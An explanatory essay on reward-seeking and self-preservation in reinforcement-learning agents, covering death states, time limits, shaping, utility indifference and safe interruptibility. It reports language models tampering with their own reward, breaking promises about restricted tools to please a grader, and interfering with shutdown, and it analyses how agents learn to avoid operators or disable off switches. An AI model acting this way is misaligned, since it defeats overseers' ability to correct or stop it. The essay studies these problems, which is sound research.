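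Training favours networks that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these networks need not aim at reward, because training favours anything that goes along with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as aiming at reward. Similarly, evolution favoured organisms that passed on their genes, but it didn't produce organisms that aim above all to do so.

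Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will arrive at a reward-maximising policy. Turner thinks their conditions don't hold in the real world, because an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

Turner treats AIXI as an exception because it maximises reward by definition. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a network's tendencies to act without building a model of the environment. His argument is therefore compatible with the theorems about AIXI and its relatives, which assume the first premise. He doubts that this premise holds for trained networks.

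The strongest theoretical reply to Turner is that a simple training algorithm can produce a network that does its own learning. Suppose only one of two levers gives a reward, and engineers occasionally swap them. A network with no memory will keep pulling the old lever until further training changes it, but one that remembers its recent rewards can learn to switch after about five failures, without further training. Turner's critics conclude that the network with memory pursues reward, although the algorithm that trained it has no model of anything.

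This reply refutes any claim based only on the training algorithm. But switching levers is weak evidence of planning, because a fixed rule such as "change levers after five failures" produces the same behaviour. Following this rule would not lead a network to guard the levers' power supply.

### How training teaches an agent to avoid a fall

Engineers usually train a walking robot in *episodes*, often in simulation. When the robot falls, the training program ends the episode and starts another with the robot intact. A *terminal state* is a state that ends an episode.

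After each step, the program compares its estimate of the robot's future reward with a target. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on agile driving, gives a standard rule for calculating the target when a collision ends the episode. In a slightly simplified form, it is

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - c)\,\hat{V}(s')$$

Here r is the reward for the step, V̂(s′) is the program's estimate of the value of the next state, and c is 1 if the step ended in a collision and 0 otherwise. After a collision, the target is just r, because the program counts no later rewards.

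Suppose a robot beside a ledge is equally likely to step off or stay back. It receives a reward of 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the program estimates the value of its future at 60. The robot steps off, receives its reward of 1 and falls. The target is 1, which is 59 below the estimate.

Some algorithms, including common versions of PPO, use this shortfall to change the robot's tendencies directly. The network gives each action a score, and the difference between the scores determines the probabilities. With a step size of 0.01, the update changes each score by 0.01 × 59 × 0.5 = 0.295, down for stepping off and up for staying back. The probability of stepping off becomes

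$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{0.59}} \approx 0.36$$

If the estimate stays at 60, a second fall lowers the probability to about 21 per cent and a third to about 9 per cent. If the robot had stayed back and reached another state worth 60, the target would have been 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4, and the probabilities would hardly have changed.

The engineers can delete the value estimates after training. The remaining network seldom steps off ledges, and nothing in it needs to represent falls, hardware or reward.

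A reward-maximising planner that values survival at 100 would step off the ledge for a final reward of 150, but the trained network would not respond to the offer unless its training had included similar ones. The network may also ignore a danger that never ended an episode in training, such as a leaking battery, even if a planner with a good model could foresee that danger.

The sign of the reward still matters, as it does in the theorems about shifted rewards. If each step brought a reward of −1 and the program estimated the value of the robot's future at −60, the target for a fall would be −1. This is 59 above the estimate, so the same update would raise the probability of stepping off to 64 per cent.

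The training program also has to use the information that an episode ended in failure. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies an established method for training agents to reach goals that discards this information. The method learns from the goals that agents reached, and it overestimates the prospects of actions that can end in failure. For example, if a route led to the goal nine times out of ten and to a crash the tenth time, a learner that ignored the crash would rate it as highly as a route that never failed.

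### A robot with a single life

The robot beside the ledge could learn from three falls because the program restarted it three times. A robot with one body and no restarts may never be able to use what it learns from its first fatal fall. According to *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a paper on learning without resets, such a robot will almost certainly enter an irreversible state eventually if its risk of doing so never drops below some fixed level above zero.

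Without restarts, it can also be hard to tell which states are irreversible. In an example from *REVERSAL-BENCH*, an object falls to the floor beyond a robot's reach. Once the object is still, successive moments look the same, just as they would if it were resting safely on the table, so a classifier that compares them can't tell the two cases apart. In ordinary training, engineers avoid this problem by specifying which states end an episode.

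A robot with a single life therefore has to learn from injuries, near misses or the wreckage of other robots, as discussed above.

### When a time limit counts as death

Training programs also end episodes for reasons unrelated to damage. A program might restart a healthy robot after 1,000 steps to give it more varied experience. If the program records this as a terminal state, it counts the value of everything afterwards as zero, just as it does for a fall. In the example above, a robot that was standing safely when time ran out would get a target of 1 instead of 60.4, and the update would discourage its last action, even though that action was harmless.

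Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tasks that end at a fixed time from tasks that could continue indefinitely. They argue that in the first kind, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. In the second, the program should still count the value of the last state when time runs out, and set later value to zero only if the environment itself ended the episode.

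They tested both methods on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. When the episode lasted 300 steps and the agent could observe the remaining time, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end. This gained it some distance, and the episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward. With the second method, the agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps but learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

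With the same body and similar rewards, a robot learned either to dive to the ground or to stay upright, depending on how the program treated the end of an episode, and it could learn either behaviour without a concept of its own destruction.

Pardo and colleagues devised a smaller problem that isolates the effect. An agent can wait in a safe state for a reward of 0, or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. Once in the trap it can't get out, and every later step gives it a reward of -1. With a fixed number of steps, the best policy is to wait until the last one and then jump. If there is more than one step, an agent that can't observe the time does best by never jumping.

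A later paper, *Learning to Locomote* (2020), reports significant improvements from treating time limits as interruptions, especially for simulated bodies that often reach the limit. It adds that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) deals with an emergency stop that a human supervisor triggers when a robot misbehaves. The method ends the run at a stop and gives the robot a reward of −1, against 0 for every other step, so the robot learns to avoid stops. Recording stops as terminal states could have the same effect without a penalty if the robot earned positive rewards for its task, because each stop would forfeit the reward expected from continuing. A designer could therefore train a robot to avoid its off switch without intending to.

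An agent that learns only to avoid being stopped can also fail at its task. In one of the paper's simulations, the supervisor stopped a lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. With an earlier method, which trained the agent only to avoid stops, the lander stayed away from the ground. With the paper's method, which also keeps the agent close to an existing policy, it landed successfully.

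### Imitators that refuse to finish

The sign of the reward can have similar effects when a program learns the reward from an expert's behaviour. In one family of methods, a second network called the *discriminator* estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the imitator. The imitator's reward increases with D. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. With either formula, these methods usually give a reward of 0 after an episode ends, although nobody deliberately chose that value.

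*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows with a three-state example how the first formula can prevent an agent from finishing a task. The expert goes from the start to a middle state and then to the goal. An imitator could instead return from the middle to the start once before finishing. The best possible discriminator for this imitator gives a reward of about 0.30 for each step to the middle, 0.48 for the step to the goal, and about 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is about 0.77 for the expert's route and about 1.06 for the detour. The imitator therefore earns more by delaying the end, even though the discriminator correctly gives the step back almost no reward.

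The second formula has the opposite effect. It gives the imitator a negative reward at every step, so the imitator may end the episode early even when the expert would have kept going. A third formula allows rewards of either sign, but it can cause the same problem early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the imitator's steps and so gives most of them negative rewards.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tried an untrained discriminator, which gave D = 0.5 for every step. With the first formula, this meant that the simulated Hopper received the same positive reward for every step. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, without using any demonstrations. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so a constant reward for continuing was enough to teach it some of what the expert could do.

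The proposed remedy is to have the discriminator learn a reward for the end state too. The end state then becomes attractive if the expert reaches it and unattractive if only the imitator does. In two tasks with a simulated robot arm, an agent using the first formula failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while an agent using the proposed method quickly learned the tasks.

The problem is still familiar to robotics researchers. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes agents with positive learned rewards that "stay alive" to collect more and so never complete their task. The paper describes preventing this by subtracting the maximum reward from every reward, so that none is positive. This suits tasks that end only in success. If breaking the robot's arm also ended the episode, the same change could train the agent to break it.

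### Language models and their graders

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had thought that an agent could come to aim at reward only if it did so early in training, before it knew what reward was. He acknowledges in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen their existing computations about reward. He now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

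He distinguishes it from finding unintended solutions, for example by writing the expected answers to a test into the code. Models often find such solutions. The AI company Anthropic ran an experiment that gradually encouraged its model Claude to alter its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

The distinction matters to the future-reward argument, although some readers replied that it rarely matters in practice. A model that aims at the number in the register holding its reward has a reason to guard that register, which a model that cheats to pass a test lacks.

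Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on the other side in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested versions of OpenAI's language model o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task.

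| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain this, because the two late copies differed only in the documents they had learned from. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes another test in which a user asked a late version for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

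These results weaken Turner's case for this kind of model, but they don't show that it maximises future reward. Højmark and colleagues measure whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to achieve something else. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

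The period over which a model seeks reward also matters. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode, and considers several related motives at least as plausible. A model that cares only about the current episode resembles an agent with a fixed horizon. It has a reward-based reason to keep running until the grader has scored its work, but not afterwards.

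In recent shutdown tests, some language models interfered with a mechanism that would have turned them off before they finished a task. This does not by itself show that they were maximising reward, because training that rewards finished tasks can also strengthen a habit of removing obstacles. Researchers could test for such a habit by giving copies of a model different beliefs about whether the grader rewards accepting shutdown. To test the future-reward argument itself, they would have to vary how much reward the model expects to lose by being shut down, and see whether it resists more when it expects to lose more.

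## Designing an agent that protects itself

Some engineers want a robot to protect itself because it works alone and costs a lot to replace. They can change the value the robot assigns to its own destruction, what its model predicts about damage, or what it experiences while it learns.

A robot that rescues climbers, for example, has to work at cliff edges, where a fall would destroy it. In camp, it gets a reward of 0.2 per step for routine jobs and runs no risk. Working carefully at the edge, it gets 1 per step and has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling before each later step. If it hurries, it gets 1.2 per step and the risk rises to 1 per cent. The discount factor is 0.99, and the engineers want the robot to work carefully at the edge.

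If the robot's model correctly predicts that a fall ends its reward, careful work is worth about 91, hurrying about 60 and staying in camp 20. The robot works carefully, and the engineers don't need to add anything. If its model predicts that reward continues after a fall, hurrying is worth 120 and careful work 100, so the robot hurries.

### A death state with a chosen reward

The engineers could add an explicit death state to the model and choose the reward the robot receives forever once it enters that state. This table gives the value of each plan.

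| What the model predicts after a fall | Camp | Careful work | Hurried work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues as before | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| No more reward | 20 | 91 | 60 |
| −1 per step forever | 20 | 82 | 11 |
| −10 per step forever | 20 | 1 | −437 |

A death reward of −1 per step makes the robot prefer careful work by a wider margin. It also keeps the robot from seeking destruction when its prospects are poor, because the death state is worth −100 and any future worth more than that is better. But if the death reward is below about −7.9 per step, the robot stays in camp, where it is safe but rescues nobody.

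Martin and colleagues point out that a model with a death state can still leave some probability missing. With a death reward of −1 per step, the death state is worth −100, while the missing probability still counts as 0. The robot would then prefer an action after which its model predicts nothing over one that leads to the death state. The engineers can prevent this by assigning the missing probability to the death state.

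The death state affects the robot's choices only if its model predicts that falling leads to it, so the engineers have to build in this prediction or teach it, for example in simulation.

### Damage signals in the reward

A damage signal can help a robot whose model leaves out the consequences of a fall. Suppose its feet slip on 10 per cent of hurried steps and 1 per cent of careful ones, and a sensor deducts a penalty from its reward for each slip. The robot will work carefully if the penalty is anywhere between about 2.2 and 80, so the engineers don't need to set it precisely. With a lower penalty the robot would hurry, and with a higher one it would stay in camp. Penalising the robot for being near the edge would be less effective, because it has to work there.

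The sensor gives no warning if a snow ledge collapses without a slip. As with other punishments, the robot learns to avoid only what the sensor measures. A robot that can disconnect the sensor may also have reason to do so, just as a reward-maximiser has reason to use a delusion box.

Damage signals can even make destruction attractive. Suppose the robot lies at the edge with a broken leg, earning nothing and receiving −0.5 per step from its damage sensors. If nobody will repair it, its future is worth −50. If it correctly predicts that a fall would end all reward, including these penalties, it has reason to roll over the edge. A death state worth −100 would prevent this.

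*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) simulates agents that have a single body and can't safely discover how fast it wears out. Nociception is the sensing of damage. In the basic design, the agent senses an activity's strain only while doing it, and assumes untried activities cause no strain. It chooses the highest-reward mix of activities whose remembered strain stays below a ceiling.

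Maass proves that when the ceiling forces such an agent to change activity, it moves to the untried activity with the highest reward, however harmful that activity is. A rescue robot with strained legs might therefore move from carrying stretchers to climbing. Without memory, the agent would treat every activity as free of strain, so the ceiling would never restrict it.

In one simulation, each machine in a fleet could do eight kinds of work. Each machine couldn't tolerate one of them, and it could find out which only through an incident. A third incident destroyed the machine. Networks trained with both a damage signal and a memory lost 15 per cent of their machines. Without the signal they lost 55 per cent, and without the memory they lost 53 per cent.

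Another version kept the signal and the memory but had no reward penalty for damage. It lost 9 per cent of its machines, which was not statistically significantly different from 15 per cent. Maass explains that damage already reduced reward by ending the machine's work. The signal was useful as information, but a separate penalty made no measurable difference.

Memory doesn't always help. A simulated care robot that lifted patients lasted about 323 months when it responded to its present damage signal, compared with 51 months without one. Adding memory shortened its life by 34 months. This robot could already work out the strain of each activity from its motors, so it didn't need to remember how much strain each one caused.

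According to Maass, a damage signal is worthwhile when an individual machine can't predict a threat, can easily avoid it and would lose a lot by ignoring it. When a simulated rover's wear followed predictably from its load, being cautious from the first day gave it most of the benefit of a damage signal without one. The rescue robot's engineers already know that falling off a cliff destroys any robot, so a damage signal is probably more useful for joints that wear at different rates in different robots.

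### Why shaping cannot create a preference for survival

Engineers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster. *Potential-based shaping* is a way of doing this without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that these extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the main step of a proof. In the discounted sum of the extra rewards, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. After T steps, only two terms remain:

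$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term tends to zero as T grows if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. The second term depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every plan.

Suppose the engineers give the cliff edge a potential of −10 and everywhere else 0. The robot receives −9.9 when it arrives at the edge and +10 when it leaves. If it leaves at the next step, the +10 is worth 9.9 after discounting and exactly cancels the penalty. If it stays longer, it receives 0.1 for each extra step, which offsets the extra discounting of the +10.

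A fall also takes the robot away from the edge, so if the potential after a fall is 0, the robot receives the same +10 for falling as for walking back to camp. Shaping therefore gives it no extra reason to leave safely rather than fall. The theorem holds for any transition probabilities, including those in a mistaken model, so if the robot's model doesn't predict that a fall ends its reward, the robot still prefers hurrying.

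The theorem requires terminal states to have a potential of 0. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when an episode ends, there is no next step at which to remove the last potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the more general condition that the remaining term must not depend on the agent's actions.

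If the engineers broke this rule by giving the state after a fall a potential of −100, the robot would receive −89 for falling, which is 99 less than before. This could make it prefer survival, but only because it in effect adds a penalty for dying. If the state after a fall lasted forever and shaping continued there, the robot would receive +1 at every later step. The discounted sum of these rewards would be 99, which would cancel the penalty.

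Shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best in the long run, but it can help a robot survive while it is learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with suitably adjusted estimates of each action's value. Shaping can therefore make a robot cautious about the edge from the start, and experience can later correct this caution. A robot with only one body may benefit a great deal from this early caution.

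### Reward for returning to a healthy state

Animals have to keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within a healthy range. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a theory in which reward is movement towards a healthy internal state. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews this framework and suggests that it could guide the design of autonomous robots. If hᵢ is the level of an internal quantity and hᵢ* is its healthy level, the agent's distance from health, D, and its reward are

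$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

The constants n and m determine how quickly need grows with distance. Suppose the rescue robot's only internal quantity is its battery charge, with a healthy level of 100 per cent. If n and m are equal, D is the number of percentage points missing. If n is 4 and m is 2, D is that number squared. Charging from 40 to 50 per cent then earns a reward of 1,100, while charging from 90 to 100 earns 100, so the same amount of power brings a larger reward when the battery is lower.

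In the simpler version, the robot loses 30 points of reward on a trip that uses 30 points of charge, and gains them back when it recharges. If it recharges ten steps later, that gain is worth 27.1 at the start of the trip, so the robot loses 2.9 overall. It therefore has no reason to leave its charger unless a rescue also earns a reward of more than 2.9.

This reward does not by itself give a fully charged robot a reason to survive. Such a robot can only lose charge and later regain it, so its future homeostatic reward is at most 0. If a fall simply ended its reward, the robot would lose nothing by falling. A robot with 40 per cent charge could still earn up to 60 by recharging, so it would have more reason to avoid a fall than a fully charged one.

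The engineers could count destruction as a distance of 1,000 from health. A fall would then reduce a fully charged robot's reward by 1,000. This is another form of death penalty, and like the death state, it works only if the robot's model predicts it.

Without discounting, homeostatic reward is a shaping reward with a potential of −D, so the rewards for leaving a healthy state and returning to it sum to 0. With discounting, the agent has reason to stay healthy because it gives more weight to the loss than to the later recovery.

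*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) defines an agent's integrity more broadly, as continuing to avoid states that irreversibly reduce its ability to act or learn. These states include a damaged processor as well as an empty battery. The paper suggests simulating such damage, for example by making sensors less precise as they wear or by damaging whatever runs the agent's policy. An agent could learn from this, but in the real world it would still have to recognise irreversible states before entering them.

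### Goals about the world instead of a reward signal

A designer can also define an agent's goal in terms of what its model represents. The rescue robot might then try to maximise the number of climbers its model predicts will reach safety. Feeding itself false rewards would not help it achieve this goal.

Like a paperclip maximiser, such a robot could accept being replaced. Suppose it expects to save 20 more climbers, and a replacement could save 19. It would sacrifice itself to save two climbers now, because the total would be 21 instead of 20. The designers may well prefer this robot to a reward-maximiser, even though it protects itself less.

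*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a more ambitious version, in which the agent's goal depends on human values. The agent first learns an accurate model of the world, including the people in it. It then uses the model to simulate how those people would value possible histories of the world.

An agent with this goal might try to change people so that they are easier to please. To discourage this, Hibbard compares how people would value the same events before and after an action. If the action has raised their valuation, the agent assigns the action a value of 0. He admits that this safeguard depends on how well the agent's model generalises from past actions to future ones, and that it is hard to imagine proving that the safeguard would prevent such actions.

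Hibbard's agent also does not assume, as AIXI does, that it will always choose well. It calculates the values that followed its past actions, learns to predict these values, and chooses the action with the highest predicted value. If engineers had removed its memory board several times, it could learn that it achieved less value afterwards, without working out how the board affects its thinking. But it would need experience of similar damage, so it could not learn directly about a fall that no robot has survived.

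### Learning with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. For the rescue robot, the mentor might be a mountain guide who can take over the controls. The robot is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the guide's actions. When the guide isn't in control, the robot takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

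They prove that the probability of Mentee handing control to its mentor tends towards zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. This holds if Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and if distant rewards are discounted enough, as they are with a constant discount factor below 1. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount. If it kept expecting to learn a lot from the mentor, it would keep handing over control and eventually exceed that amount.

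In an experiment on a ten-by-ten grid, each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

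The guarantee covers only the safety of Mentee's exploration. A robot that starts out thinking falls are harmless may not learn otherwise from a guide who never falls, so it may still go over the edge to reach a climber below.

The guide could instead block dangerous actions as the robot attempts them. Cohen and colleagues think this is better when the guide can recognise the danger in time. But the guide may not recognise that a complicated and unfamiliar sequence of actions is dangerous when the robot tries it, even if the guide would avoid those actions.

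They also compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to prevent irreversible injuries but allow smaller ones. Engineers could similarly train the robot on a safety rope, so that it survives each fall but loses some reward. The robot would then have to learn that it survives because of the rope.

### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

Designers may also want an agent to accept being switched off. A rescue robot that expects a future worth 91 has reason to resist its operators if being off is worth 0 to it.

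Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposes compensating an agent for a particular event so that it doesn't care whether the event happens. Let u be the agent's original utility function, and suppose a random event X determines whether the operators switch it off. U₁ is the expected utility if they do and U₀ the expected utility if they don't, given the same history up to that point. The new utility of an outcome ω is

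$$v(\omega) = \begin{cases} u(\omega) - U_1 + U_0 & \text{if they switch it off} \\ u(\omega) & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

For the rescue robot, U₁ is 0 and U₀ is 91, so being switched off is now worth 91. If the probability of shutdown is p, the robot's expected utility is 91p + 91(1 − p), which is 91 whatever the value of p. Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before the event don't depend on p, so it has no reason to raise or lower the chance of shutdown.

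This also means the robot acts as though shutdown won't happen. If it may be switched off at noon, it could start carrying a climber along a narrow ledge at five to twelve, because it gives no weight to the chance that shutdown will leave the climber stranded. The engineers would have to finish the rescue by other means or delay the shutdown.

Armstrong prefers an event with a fixed probability, such as a quantum measurement. If the agent discovered that shutdown was certain, calculating the compensation could involve dividing zero by zero. He also warns that an agent that can rewrite itself might not keep the correction. For example, another agent could threaten to destroy any system that used the correction.

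In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong study temporary interruptions, in which an operator takes control and later gives it back. They want the agent to learn as though the interruptions would not happen again, so that it doesn't learn to avoid or seek them.

Suppose continuing to the edge is worth 90 to the rescue robot and turning back is worth 20, but an operator makes it turn back half the time. The learning method Sarsa estimates values from the actions actually taken, including those the operator forces, so it would value the usual path at about 55. If a hidden route were worth 80, the robot would learn to take it and avoid the operator.

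Another method, Q-learning, estimates values by assuming that the robot will take the best action next. It would still value the usual path at 90, so the robot would have no reason to hide. Orseau and Armstrong show that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in their sense, and that a modified version of Sarsa can be too.

However, an operator may stop the robot because they see loose rock ahead. Safe interruptibility prevents the robot from learning to avoid the place where the operator stopped it, although avoiding that place would help the robot survive. The operator could send a separate warning about the rock, so that the robot can learn about the danger without learning to avoid the operator.

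### Agents that seek their own end

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards to make an agent end itself once it is competent enough to do so. They hope it would do this before it improved itself enough to threaten people. Unlike many other safeguards, this one doesn't require designers to specify which behaviour should trigger it.

They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous in itself, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself would be very difficult. A rescue robot that receives −1 at every step could walk off a cliff while carrying a climber. This would take very little competence, so the robot might destroy itself long before it posed any wider threat.

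If the robot couldn't reach its own switch, it might try to make its operators use it. For example, if they switch off any robot that endangers a climber, the robot would have reason to endanger a climber.

An off switch might not be enough for the robot either. If it expects its engineers to restart it, being off doesn't reduce the number of negative rewards it will receive. It would still value its future at −100 and permanent destruction at 0, so it would have reason to choose the cliff over the off switch, or to stop the engineers from restarting it.

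### Guarding against accidents and accepting shutdown

A designer can, in principle, make an agent that protects itself but accepts shutdown, by assigning different values to a fall and to a shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* attributes self-preserving behaviour to the combination of an agent's goal, environment and available actions, so changing these can change the behaviour. With Armstrong's correction, the rescue robot would lose a future worth 91 by falling but nothing by being switched off, so it would have reason to avoid the cliff but no reason to resist its operators.

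The compensation has to change with the value of the robot's future. Suppose the engineers fix it at 91, and a damaged motor then reduces the value of the robot's future to 40. Being switched off is worth 51 more than continuing, so the robot has reason to press the switch itself or to provoke someone else into pressing it. If an upgrade instead raised the value of its future to 120, it would have reason to resist being switched off.

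Indifference also gives the robot no reason to keep the switch working. If removing the radio receiver for shutdown commands saved enough weight to raise its reward by 1 per cent, the robot would remove it. The engineers could make the robot stop whenever the receiver failed, and compensate it only for shutdowns caused by genuine commands. The robot would then lose its future reward if it removed the receiver, so it would have a reason to protect the receiver.

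This arrangement requires the robot to distinguish real commands from accidents and sabotage. Suppose a rock hits the receiver and produces a signal that looks like a shutdown command. If the robot expects compensation for any such signal, it has no reason to protect itself from the rock. If it expects compensation only for commands sent by an operator, it may have reason to resist a real command that it mistakes for a fault.
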